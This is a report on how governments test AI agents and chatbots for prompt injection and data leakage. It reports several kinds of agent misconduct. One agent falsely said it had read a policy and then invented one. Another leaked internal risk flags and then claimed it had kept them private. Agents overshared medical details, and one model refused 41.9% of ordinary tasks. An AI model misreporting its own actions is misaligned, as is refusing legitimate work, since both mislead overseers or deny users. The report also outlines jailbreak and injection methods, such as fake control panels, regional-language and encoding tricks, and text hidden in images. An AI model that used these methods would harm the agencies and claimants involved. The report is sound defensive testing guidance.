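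Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, as C does, were more vulnerable than those that write code or operate a computer screen. The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The researchers identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those families each came from a single participant. The most successful family, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A closed team of five or six testers could easily have missed that family.

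CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming competitions are especially useful now that models resist known fixed attacks. These competitions have become regular, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the competition in late 2025 and through August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest against production agents, which is closer to what an agency needs than a test of bare models.

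Even so, a competition that tests Claude or Gemini won't show whether C's service account opens too many files. For that, the benefits agency would have to offer its own copy of C, with the fake claimants, and accept that strangers will learn something about how the real one works. It should first run its own fixed set of attacks, so that it doesn't pay prizes for faults it could have found overnight. It should also keep successful attacks private until it has repaired the faults they exposed.

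## How a data leakage test is designed and run

A system that resists every prompt injection can still leak data. Suppose a caseworker asks Agent B, the staff assistant, to write to a landlord about a late housing payment. B finds the reason in the case notes and writes that the tenant missed an appointment because she was in a psychiatric hospital. Nobody attacked B, and the caseworker was allowed to read the notes, but the landlord had no right to the medical information in the letter.

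Injection is only one cause of leakage, so testers also have to try ordinary requests. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a status update. Each task required the agent to include some details and leave out others. On average, the agents disclosed something they shouldn't have in 67.9% of tasks.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 office tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked in 32.5% of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

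Both sets of tasks are deliberately hard. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych used a search program to find situations likely to make an agent leak. The leak rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but don't predict how often a released system will leak. The software around the model also matters, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different agent program, OpenClaw. An agency therefore has to test its whole system rather than rely on the model's published score.

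Both studies define a leak using contextual integrity, the idea that whether it is right to share information depends on the context, including who receives it. For each test, someone has to write down which facts must not reach which people. Guo and colleagues also checked that an agent could finish each task without the protected facts, because otherwise a test might penalise the agent for doing its job.

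### Six channels and a test for each

The system prompt is the easiest channel to test. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords out of it. Testers should therefore first read the prompt and consider what harm it would do if it were public. They then add a canary, a unique made-up secret that they will recognise if it leaks, and ask the chatbot for the prompt directly, in summary, in translation and a piece at a time. If the canary leaks, the agency should assume that anyone can read the rest of the prompt.

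To test for leaks from retrieved documents, a tester signs in as a user without permission to see a particular file and asks about its contents. The tester checks both the answer and the retrieval log, which records the passages the system fetched.

To test whether one person's session can leak into another's, a tester signs in to Agent C as one fake claimant, mentions an invented illness and signs out. The tester then signs in as a second claimant and asks about the illness. The test is worth repeating with both sessions open at once, because some faults in shared storage appear only then. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, attacked simple agents built on five models. When an agent kept past records in memory, every attack extracted all the records the agent had fetched. An agent that searched documents disclosed something in 80–98% of attempts,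 but rarely everything.

Testers need to read tool-call arguments, such as the text of an email, directly, because an agent's own account of its calls can be wrong. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), an agent handling a refund told the customer about the company's internal risk flags, then reported that it had kept them private. Testers need to read failed calls too. Goel and Gurevych saw an agent disclose medical information in a calendar action that didn't go through.

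An agency that runs several agents together should also read the messages between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents built on older models such as GPT-4o. Sensitive data reached the final output in 27.2% of runs, but it reached the output, the agents' messages or their shared memory in 68.9%. *AgentLeak* counts any unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak. An agency might be less strict about messages that stay within its own systems, though these are usually logged.

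To test links and images, testers set up a web server they control, then try to get B to produce an image or link whose address contains a canary. If the server receives the canary before anyone clicks, the chat window is loading content automatically.

Testers should check logs and analytics last, after the other tests have left canaries in them. They search error reports, usage dashboards and any monitoring service run by a supplier. The main log will probably contain canaries, which is acceptable if only authorised people can open it, but a canary in a weekly usage report sent to the whole department is a leak.

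### Planting canaries and fictitious records

A good set of planted data includes more than random codes. El Yagoubi and colleagues used unique markers, fake identifiers in a valid format (such as social security numbers), and facts stated in ordinary language. They compared ways of finding leaks in 1,000 pieces of text.

| Detection method | Leaks found | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
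| Search for markers | 8.0% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Judge model alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Patterns miss so much because most personal information has no fixed format. A program can recognise a social security number by its groups of three, two and four digits, but no such pattern matches a note that a claimant is the only wheelchair user on Mill Lane. If B turns this into "a disabled tenant on Mill Lane", the answer contains no name or number, but any neighbour would know who it meant. A pattern match also doesn't show whether the person reading a phone number is allowed to have it.

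Exact searches work better when an attacker asks for the records themselves. Huang and colleagues labelled 200 outputs by hand and found leaks in 100. An exact search missed 12 of those leaks. The attacks in that study were meant to make agents reproduce stored material, which probably explains most of the difference. An agency that tests B with ordinary requests should expect more paraphrase and rely less on exact matching.

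The system may also leak a canary in altered form. Before the test, a program can generate several versions of each one: reversed, spelled out letter by letter, with spaces added, or in a common computer encoding. The program should search the whole conversation as well as each reply, in case the system reveals a code in parts. To catch paraphrases and translations, testers give a judge model the planted fact and ask whether a reader could learn it from the output. A person should check a sample of the judge model's decisions.

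Canaries should include ordinary personal details as well as data that looks like a password. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Training has evidently made models less likely to leak data that looks secret. For the benefits agency, the more revealing canaries would be an invented hospital stay, a debt to a brother-in-law or a new partner who stays over at weekends.

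Each place should have its own canary. If the same invented illness appears in both a case note and a letter, a leak won't show which one B had read.

### Checking every role against every document

Canaries show that something has leaked, but testers also need to know who was allowed to see what. They draw up a table of user roles and documents, and test every cell. A full table for Agent B would be large, so this example uses three roles and four documents. Claimant 18 has left a violent partner, and her notes contain her new address.

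| User | Internal guidance | Claimant 17's notes | Claimant 18's notes | Fraud referral about claimant 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker for claimant 17 | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Team manager | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Fraud investigator | Allow | Allow | Deny | Allow |

The officials responsible for the records should fill in the table, because developers may not know that a manager can't see fraud referrals. The testers then create an account for each role and put a different canary in each document. They write five questions per document. The first names the document, the second asks for a fact in it, and the third describes the claimant without a name or number. The fourth asks for a summary of several cases, and the fifth asks for a draft letter. Asking all five questions ten times for each of the table's 12 cells takes 600 runs.

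Questions that don't name the claimant matter because some protections depend on names. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a confidentiality filter whose detection rate fell to about 74% when users asked about a project without naming it.

Suppose the caseworker asks which claimants have moved this month. B's answer doesn't mention claimant 18, but the retrieval log shows that B fetched her notes. The cell still fails, because nothing would have stopped B from including her address in the answer. The developers need to fix the permissions on the search.

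Next the caseworker asks why claimant 17's payment is on hold, and B replies that the fraud team is looking into it. B found this without opening the referral, because a colleague had mentioned it in claimant 17's notes. Every document permission worked correctly, but the caseworker still learned something they aren't allowed to know under the table. To prevent this, the agency could move such remarks into a separate field with its own access rule. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes access rules for fields as well as whole documents, and warns that checking a user's identity before retrieval isn't enough, because ordinary permissions can't easily control what a model does with text it already has.

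The eight "allow" cells also need testing. If the manager asks for claimant 18's address and B refuses, that cell fails too.

The results depend heavily on what enforces the table. The survey reports that when the database itself blocked records that a user wasn't entitled to see, leakage between customers of a shared system fell from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. At a rate of 0.2%, a test of 100 queries would have about an 82% chance of finding no leaks. *ARBITER* (2025) instead used a language model to decide who could see what, and the model was right 85% of the time. At that accuracy, B would decide wrongly in about 90 of the 600 runs. A model may be a useful extra check, but it shouldn't be the only one.

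Even a strict database relies on correct labels, and the survey found that some defences fail when 5–10% of labels are wrong. A test copy filled with correctly labelled fake documents can't reveal wrong labels in the real index. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, points out that staff often put personal information in files without realising that an AI system will later index them. Someone at the benefits agency may have pasted a real claimant's letter, as an example, into guidance that every role can read. Before release, the agency should also search the real index for personal data and check a sample of its labels.

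The table also doesn't cover cases where someone other than the user is the final reader. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails from many people, and argues for fixed access rules that don't depend on the model's judgment. When B drafts a letter to a landlord, testers need a second table, with recipients down the side and facts along the top. The landlord may learn the date and amount of the payment, but not the tenant's income or why the payment is late.

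### The joint test by Korea and Singapore

In January 2026, the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes published a test of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios. The agents prepared for new employees' first day, scheduled meetings, handled refunds, published blog posts, analysed sales data and made bookings. Half the tasks needed more than one set of tools, such as a database and an email account. Another language model played the user, who could be impatient.

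The institutes tested three models, which they did not name. Model A was large and had closed weights, which outsiders can't download. Model B was also large and Model C was smaller, both with open weights. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 660 runs.

The institutes looked for three kinds of leak: disclosing something sensitive in itself, such as a password; sending internal notes to an outsider; and breaking a company's rules on sharing data. For each task, the testers wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no conditions covering correctness and safety. They kept the conditions factual, so a judge model decided whether an email contained an API key (a type of password for software), not whether it contained anything sensitive. If an agent never sent the email, the testers marked the condition "not applicable" so that the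 agent didn't get credit for failing at the task.

In each cell below, Singapore's result comes first and Korea's second.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every safety condition | 56.9% / 34.5% | 35.5% / 13.5% | 14.4% / 2.9% |
| Runs that met every safety and correctness condition | 39.4% / 8.2% | 13.6% / 2.9% | 2.1% / 0% |
| Individual safety conditions met | 84.1% / 79.4% | 69.5% / 59.5% | 63.5% / 59.6% |
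| Safety conditions not applicable | 4.5% / 16.4% | 12.1% / 18.3% | 26.0% / 82.0% |

Model C's 59.6% in Korea means very little because the agent usually failed before it could leak data, which left only 47 conditions to score. The two institutes also got very different results from the same models and scenarios, which they attribute to differences in their set-ups and in the software that ran the agents. Similar problems could easily mislead two agencies comparing leakage rates for the same assistant.

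Human reviewers checked 10% of the runs. They disagreed with the judge model on 6% of correctness scores in Singapore and 7% in Korea, but on 18% of safety scores in both. A common error by the judge model was to count a run as a violation when the agent had read sensitive information but hadn't passed it on. Some of the unsafe runs in the table therefore probably weren't leaks. But the reviewers also found real leaks, even when agents had clear instructions about what not to share. In one run, an agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy but said it had read it, then made up a policy and followed that instead.

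The institutes refined the test and reported on a second round in June, with 12 scenarios and a different set of models. Baek and colleagues also began counting it as a failure when an agent used more data than the task needed or accessed records outside the task. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every correctness condition in all their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. The best model was fully safe in all 60 runs of Singapore's own scenarios but in only 33 of 55 runs of Korea's, so a perfect score on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

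Human reviewers agreed with the judge much more often this time, on 99.3% of the conditions they checked in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. In one of the remaining disagreements, an agent had to summarise software fault reports and remove any secrets, but it read only the reports' titles. The judge rated this safe, while the human reviewer said the agent's handling of secrets hadn't been tested.

### Singapore's 2026 Red Teaming Challenge

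Also in January 2026, Singapore brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to attack AI applications. They included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a three-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which participants score by obtaining a secret code, or flag, from each target. They attacked seven simulated apps in English and the same seven in a language from their own region, such as Khmer, Thai or Hindi.

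Two of the apps hid a secret phrase or password in their instructions. Three others could expose files or credentials on the computers behind them, including one that summarised web pages but would fetch any address, even one inside the private network. The last two tested actions rather than leakage. One was a vending machine that could be manipulated into selling a drink below its price, and the other an invoice system that would change a payment account in response to text hidden in an image, an attack much like the one on Agent C. Everyone obtained at least one flag in each language, but only six people obtained all the flags.

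IMDA sorted the attacks into four approaches and calculated how often attempts succeeded.

| Approach | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request through language or phrasing | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changing the spelling, encoding or format of the text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

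IMDA concludes that the apps were generally more vulnerable in regional languages. The figures clearly support this for the first two approaches. Technical tasks worked about equally well in English and regional languages, and appeals to politeness or authority worked better in English. The comparison is imperfect because participants attacked the same apps twice and could use what they had learned the first time. The apps also ran on two fairly small open models, so the rates may differ for a leading commercial model.

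IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary of the event, describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret from an app in English. The same app revealed the secret immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer. Luck may have played a part, since another Khmer question extracted the secret from an app on one occasion but not on another, when only the secret itself was different.

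An agency that tests only in English could miss serious leaks. Translating its English tests wouldn't be enough, so each language needs tests written by people who speak it. Singaporean participants found that formal Malay translated from English worked less well than everyday Malay. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within half an hour, then tried the same approach on apps in other languages with less success.

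Those tests should also reflect how people type. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a Thai bank's staff chatbot that testers questioned in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mix of Thai and English. If many of the benefits agency's claimants speak Spanish, its Spanish-speaking caseworkers could write similar tests, including messages that switch between Spanish and English.

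### Blocking leaks without blocking the work

The easiest way to pass a leakage test is to refuse to answer. Goel and Gurevych found that Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, which looks like a small difference. But GPT-5.4 had refused 41.9% of the tasks, and Opus only 1.7%. To allow for this, they calculated

leakage when the agent attempts the task = overall leakage ÷ (1 − refusal rate).

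This gives about 14% for Opus and 32% for GPT-5.4. An agency that looked only at overall leakage might choose a system that refuses much of its staff's work and is still prone to leaking data when it does the rest.

Filters can also make an agent less useful. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private details from each draft before an agent sent it. Average leakage across three agents fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of drafts with all the necessary information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it removed details that the recipient needed. A filter that removes every address would stop B from giving a caseworker the address for a letter.

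Instructions in the prompt worked better. In one version, the agent had to name the recipient and state what was appropriate for that person before writing. Leakage fell about as far as it had with the filter, and the share of complete drafts rose to 86.3%. The experiment included no attackers, though, and an injection might override such an instruction.

For B, the agency could enforce document permissions in the database and add the instruction about recipients for drafts. It could then limit automatic filters to data with a recognisable format, such as card numbers, so that they don't remove the names and addresses caseworkers need. After each change, the testers should run all 12 cells of the table again, because a stricter B may pass the four "deny" cells by withholding too much, and so fail the other eight.

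## How the United Kingdom and Singapore tested their own systems

The UK and Singapore have both published accounts of how they test their own AI systems. In the UK, one team spent more than two years developing and testing a single public chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. Singapore built shared testing tools that many agencies can use on their own applications, and also tried using AI agents as testers.

### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

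GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot from the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website. *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record GDS published in October 2025, describes a system much like the fictional Agent A. The chatbot answers only from guidance that is already public. To build its index, GDS cut about 700,000 pages to about 100,000, mainly by removing documents likely to contain personal data. The filter uses each document's metadata, such as its type, and removes whole documents rather than individual names.

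This method filters a huge website with little effort, but it can't spot a name on an otherwise ordinary guidance page. That matters little for GOV.UK Chat, because anyone can already read the page. The same filter would be far too weak for Agent B, whose index is full of personal data that caseworkers need.

Outsiders can't easily plant an instruction in the index either. Software adds a page automatically when a department publishes or updates it, so an attacker would need a publisher's account or have to get a publisher to copy hostile text into a page. GDS's record doesn't mention any test of this route.

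When someone asks GOV.UK Chat a question, a program first looks for text formatted like a phone number, email address or payment card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user. A model also sorts questions into categories, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer, and picks one of a fixed set of responses. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), one guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the chatbot writes an answer, and another checks the answer afterwards. The second uses a language model to look for problems such as unwanted advice or the wrong tone, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

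Like any pattern search, the first check will miss a lot. People also volunteer personal information. GDS removed personal details from several public comments under its blog post *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), and a commenter on its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), offered a passport number and a visa application number.

GDS expects the answer guardrail to catch most personal data that gets past the first check. But by the time it runs, the system has already stored the question and sent it to the model. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and its staff also analyse them in Google BigQuery, a separate data service. A leakage test of GOV.UK Chat should cover these stores too, because the guardrail can't keep personal details out of them.

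The answer guardrail also makes the chatbot feel slower, because it checks the complete answer before users see any of it. Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, and they were more satisfied when GDS simulated shorter waits. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its guardrails.

### Security reviews and red teaming

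GDS completed three reviews in September 2025:

- a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's personal data
- a review under Secure by Design, the government's framework for building security into a service from the start
- an IT Health Check, in which security testers look for weaknesses in a system

The IT Health Check included attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tried to jailbreak it. GDS reports that both groups of testers found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

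GDS had good reason to take that warning seriously, because its chatbot had produced output of this kind during internal testing, as the team disclosed in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post about jailbreaking. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools, helped GDS strengthen the guardrails before the first large pilot and later took part in red teaming.

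GDS's summary of these tests doesn't include the number of attacks, the success rate or the routes testers tried, so another agency couldn't use the results as a benchmark for its own chatbot, though it could copy the process.

The tests GDS describes were mainly about what the chatbot might say. The transparency record lists two risks, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers, and deals with personal data separately. GDS also judged each new version of the chatbot by six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and "reputational safety", but none was specifically about leakage. These priorities make sense for a chatbot that retrieves only public guidance, but they would be wrong for Agent B, which could give a polite and accurate answer containing another claimant's address.

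### The pilots and the 508 blocked attempts

GDS let people use the chatbot in stages.

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week app pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Release to app users without publicity, from March 26, 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 by mid-May |

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots and that the guardrails blocked all of them. That is about one attempt for every 52 questions, if each attempt took one question. The blocked attempts are encouraging evidence that the guardrails can handle the kinds of attack ordinary users think of.

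GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If the guardrails flagged them, the result is partly circular, because the count might omit attacks that fooled the guardrails. A person reading the conversations could find such attacks, but GDS's evaluators scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot, about 5% of the questions. In the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to about half the questions. GDS also uses software to flag possible problems for human review, but that software could miss the same attacks as the guardrails.

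The users were also unlikely to be determined attackers. GDS had recruited them to try an information service, and most had no reason to keep going after a refusal. People competing for prizes in Gray Swan's contest, by contrast, broke every model at least occasionally. GOV.UK Chat also uses earlier messages as context (*About GOV.UK Chat*, 2025), so a persistent attacker could spread an attack over several harmless-looking messages.

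The figure doesn't measure leakage. GDS defines a jailbreak as an attempt to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, so extracting part of the system prompt might not count. To measure leakage, GDS would have to plant canaries and search for them in answers and logs.

The total also combines two pilots, and GDS made significant changes to the chatbot between them. GDS doesn't give separate figures, so nobody outside the team can tell how many of the 508 attempts targeted the newer version. Even if all 508 had targeted one version and failed, attacks on it could still succeed at a low rate.

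### A wider release and plans for agents

GDS announced the chatbot on May 14, 2026, after further safety checks with AISI and other security experts. It had used the quiet release in March to see whether the safety measures worked in real conditions. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the app had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the chatbot after signing in. The chatbot is no longer limited to the small, invited audience of the pilots, so attackers can reach it more easily, though having to sign in may discourage some of them.

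The chatbot's audience has changed more than the chatbot itself. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that in August the chatbot was still experimental and still answered only from GOV.UK guidance. GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes the app as a beta. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

GDS also wants the chatbot to carry out simple transactions, hand users over to a department's staff or AI agent, and work inside departments' own services. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes an early prototype agent that GDS is trying in test environments. The agent can choose an "action", such as registering vehicle ownership, or a "skill", which contains knowledge about a longer process. It can also switch "modes", for example from exploring options to a more careful mode with extra verification.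 A separate government plan, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, includes an agent that might update someone's driving licence address or register them with a doctor. That agent could be available nationally from late 2027.

Each of these features would need tests that the current chatbot doesn't.

| Planned feature | What it would add to the attack surface | A useful test |
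|---|---|---|
| Looking up someone's record | Private data in the prompt | Sign in as one fake user and try to get another's record |
| Changing a record | Actions that an attacker could trigger | Compare the database before and after each attack |
| Handing over to a department | Instructions and personal details passing between systems | Put a canary and a harmless injected instruction in the chat, then see what reaches the department |
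| Working inside a department's service | New documents and permissions | Test every user role against every type of document |
| Switching modes | A chance to talk the agent out of its careful mode | Ask for a sensitive action while the agent is in its exploratory mode |

GOV.UK Chat already lets a model choose from a fixed set of responses. A wrong choice produces a bad answer or an unnecessary refusal. If the set included registering a vehicle, a wrong choice could change an official record. The pilots' 508 blocked attempts would help little in estimating that risk, because none of them could have changed a record.

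### Singapore's shared tools

GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, offers other agencies Litmus for testing applications and Sentinel for adding guardrails. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) advises agencies to use both before launching an application.

GovTech's *Litmus* page describes a service for testing the safety and security of generative AI applications. An agency can use Litmus through a web application or connect it to the software its developers use to build and release code. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* explains that, once connected, Litmus can run tests automatically after every code change. Agencies get a centrally approved set of tests for basic risks and can add their own, including simulations of how their users behave. GovTech still labelled Litmus a "proof of concept" in May 2025.

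GovTech describes the Litmus reports in general terms, as covering performance, interface faults and bugs. A public toolkit offers a closer look at how such a test works. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives instructions for running IMDA's data disclosure test:

1. The tester selects the application's endpoint, the address where it accepts requests from other software, and enters an access key.
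2. The tester chooses the "Data Disclosure" tests and supplies a key for a judge model, which is GPT-4o in the example.
3. The tester names the run and decides how many prompts to send.
4. When the run finishes, the tester downloads a report or a more detailed file of results.

A hurried tester could send only a few prompts, so anyone reading the test report should check how many were sent. The judge model has to read the application's answers, so if a tester used real case notes and an outside company ran the judge model, the test itself could leak the notes. Using fake records avoids this.

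Sentinel checks an application's inputs and outputs while people are using the application. The application sends text to Sentinel, and the agency can adjust how confident a guardrail must be before it flags something. Sentinel works with any language model. GovTech listed five guardrails in its 2025 documentation.

| Guardrail | Text it checks | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Input and output | Offensive content, including local slang and context |
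| PromptGuard | Input | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Off-Topic | Input | Irrelevant requests |
| Cloak | Input and output | Personal information |
| System-Prompt-Leakage | Output | Substantial parts of the system prompt |

Sentinel was in a closed beta for government use. The check for system prompt leakage and a direct connection to Cloak were both "coming soon".

The protection these guardrails give an application depends on what its developers send them. Agent B's developers would have to send PromptGuard the retrieved letters as well as the caseworker's question, then test whether it recognises injections in letters. They should also run Litmus again with Sentinel switched on, because that is the version people will use.

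GovTech publishes some comparisons of models, but they don't measure leakage. In one test from its *Responsible AI Bench*, models receive 50 hostile prompts on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm in four Singaporean settings. A judge model counts how often the models refuse or safely redirect the request.

### AI agents as testers

Singapore has also tried using AI agents to do some of the testing. In August 2025, Google and three government agencies began a four-month trial called the AI Agents Sandbox. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the results. The trial used computer-use agents, which view a website on screen and click and type as a person would. The agents checked the quality of government websites, ran safety tests on chatbots, and helped people apply for social assistance.

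Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agents in the chatbot trial entered test prompts through different user interfaces with almost complete accuracy, across different languages and formats. Using agents this way could save a lot of manual work, especially with a purchased chatbot that has no endpoint that a testing tool can connect to. It also tests the page that users see, including any links and images.

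Entering the prompts is the easier part of the job. An agent can enter a weak attack correctly, and someone still has to decide whether the chatbot's reply is a failure. The agency acknowledges that the process had some errors.

Early in the trial, the agents' default safety filters also interrupted the testing by blocking some test prompts because they looked harmful. An agency that wants to use an agent this way may have to arrange weaker filters with the supplier, and should keep that configuration away from ordinary users.

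The sandbox also tested whether attackers could manipulate the agents. In the website and social assistance trials, testers exposed the agents to pages where malicious instructions might plausibly appear, for example in advertisements. The injected text could lead an agent to treat a harmful action as a necessary step towards its goal. In the social assistance trial, the agent sometimes went to other, potentially malicious websites because it mistook text on the page for an instruction. Neither published account gives a success rate, so the results don't show how serious this weakness was.

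This is also a risk for an agent that tests chatbots, because it has to read their replies. A compromised chatbot's replies could include an instruction to record every test as a pass. An agency should therefore give its testing agent no access to real data, and have a person or a separate program check the agent's results against the original conversations.

Testers in the social assistance trial found two ways data can leak without an attacker. Computer-use agents work from screenshots, which can capture identification numbers or financial details that the agents don't need. Also, when the testers gave the agent information irrelevant to the application, in a significant number of cases it entered some of that information in the form, and it only occasionally asked a person first.

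The benefits agency could face this problem even if it never released an agent of its own. Claimants may soon use commercial agents to fill in its forms, and those agents may include a medical history that the agency did not request. The agency would then have to protect that data, and Agent B might later retrieve it.

### One dedicated team or a central service

GOV.UK Chat received far more attention than most agencies could give a chatbot. For the web pilot alone, GDS ran 99 usability tests and 30 hours of interviews and observations, and its evaluators scored more than a thousand answers. Much of this work focused on usefulness rather than security, but the team learned in detail how people used the chatbot.

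The British government tries to spread the cost by sharing its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with departments. GDS asks departments planning a public chatbot to contact it early so that they don't pay for the same work twice. A department that used GOV.UK Chat could benefit from its existing tests, but would need new ones for any documents or actions it added. Singapore shares the testing tools instead, so agencies can build different applications without each developing a complete set of tests.

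Shared tools are the only realistic way to test a large number of systems. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo said that Singapore's public officers had built about 18,000 bots. One person testing one bot a day would need about 80 years to test them all. Automated tests could cover the simple bots and identify a smaller group for people to examine.

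The central team also has to know which agents exist. Thian reports in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* that GovTech is building a registry of agents and their owners as it prepares to offer agents to about 150,000 officers. If the registry also recorded each agent's data sources and permissions, GovTech could see which agents needed more than the standard tests.

GovTech's standard tests can't cover access rules specific to one agency, such as a rule that a caseworker is allowed to read claimant 17's notes but not claimant 18's. Someone at the benefits agency has to write that rule down, create fake records to test it and decide whether an answer breaks it. A central service can then run the test, and may also be able to reuse an attack found at one agency to protect the others.

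Neither country's testing is fully independent. AISI brings outside expertise to GOV.UK Chat, but it belongs to the same government department as GDS, and GDS writes the public account of the results. In Singapore, GovTech makes Litmus, Sentinel and some of the applications that agencies use. Developers who build both a guardrail and its tests may overlook the same attack in both, and a weakness in Sentinel could affect every application that relies on it.

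In August 2026, CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* reported that the country was trying out a public chatbot similar in purpose to GOV.UK Chat. Because the service is so prominent, Singapore may soon need dedicated testers for it as well as the shared tools.

The benefits agency could rely mostly on shared tests for Agent A. For Agents B and C, its own staff should write tests based on real office procedures and run them through the central service after every change. Before releasing C, it should also bring in testers who did not build C or its guardrails, and publish how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

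## What test results prove and how to decide on release

An official deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs more than the number of attacks testers tried and the number that succeeded. The official also has to work out how high the true success rate could be, given the size of the test, and whether the agency could cope with an attack that gets through.

### What a clean result rules out

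Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug never causes the effect. It does put a limit on how common the effect could be.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula:

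upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attack attempts fail, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is close to 3/n. GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in its pilots, which gives a limit of 3/508, or about 0.6%. If the true success rate were higher than that, all 508 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about 0.6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

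The last column below shows what an attacker with 200 tries could expect if the true rate were at the limit.

| Clean attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | Almost 100% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 92% |
| 508 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, reports a zero result well. One of its defences let through no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives both the zero and an upper limit of 1.58%, calculated with a slightly more cautious formula than the table uses.

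The limit applies separately to each goal. Drug regulators use the 3/n rule for subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If testers divide 500 attempts equally among five goals and none succeeds, the limit for each goal is 3%, not 0.6%. The benefits agency should therefore use most of its attempts to test the goals that would cause the most damage if an attacker achieved them, such as changing a bank account.

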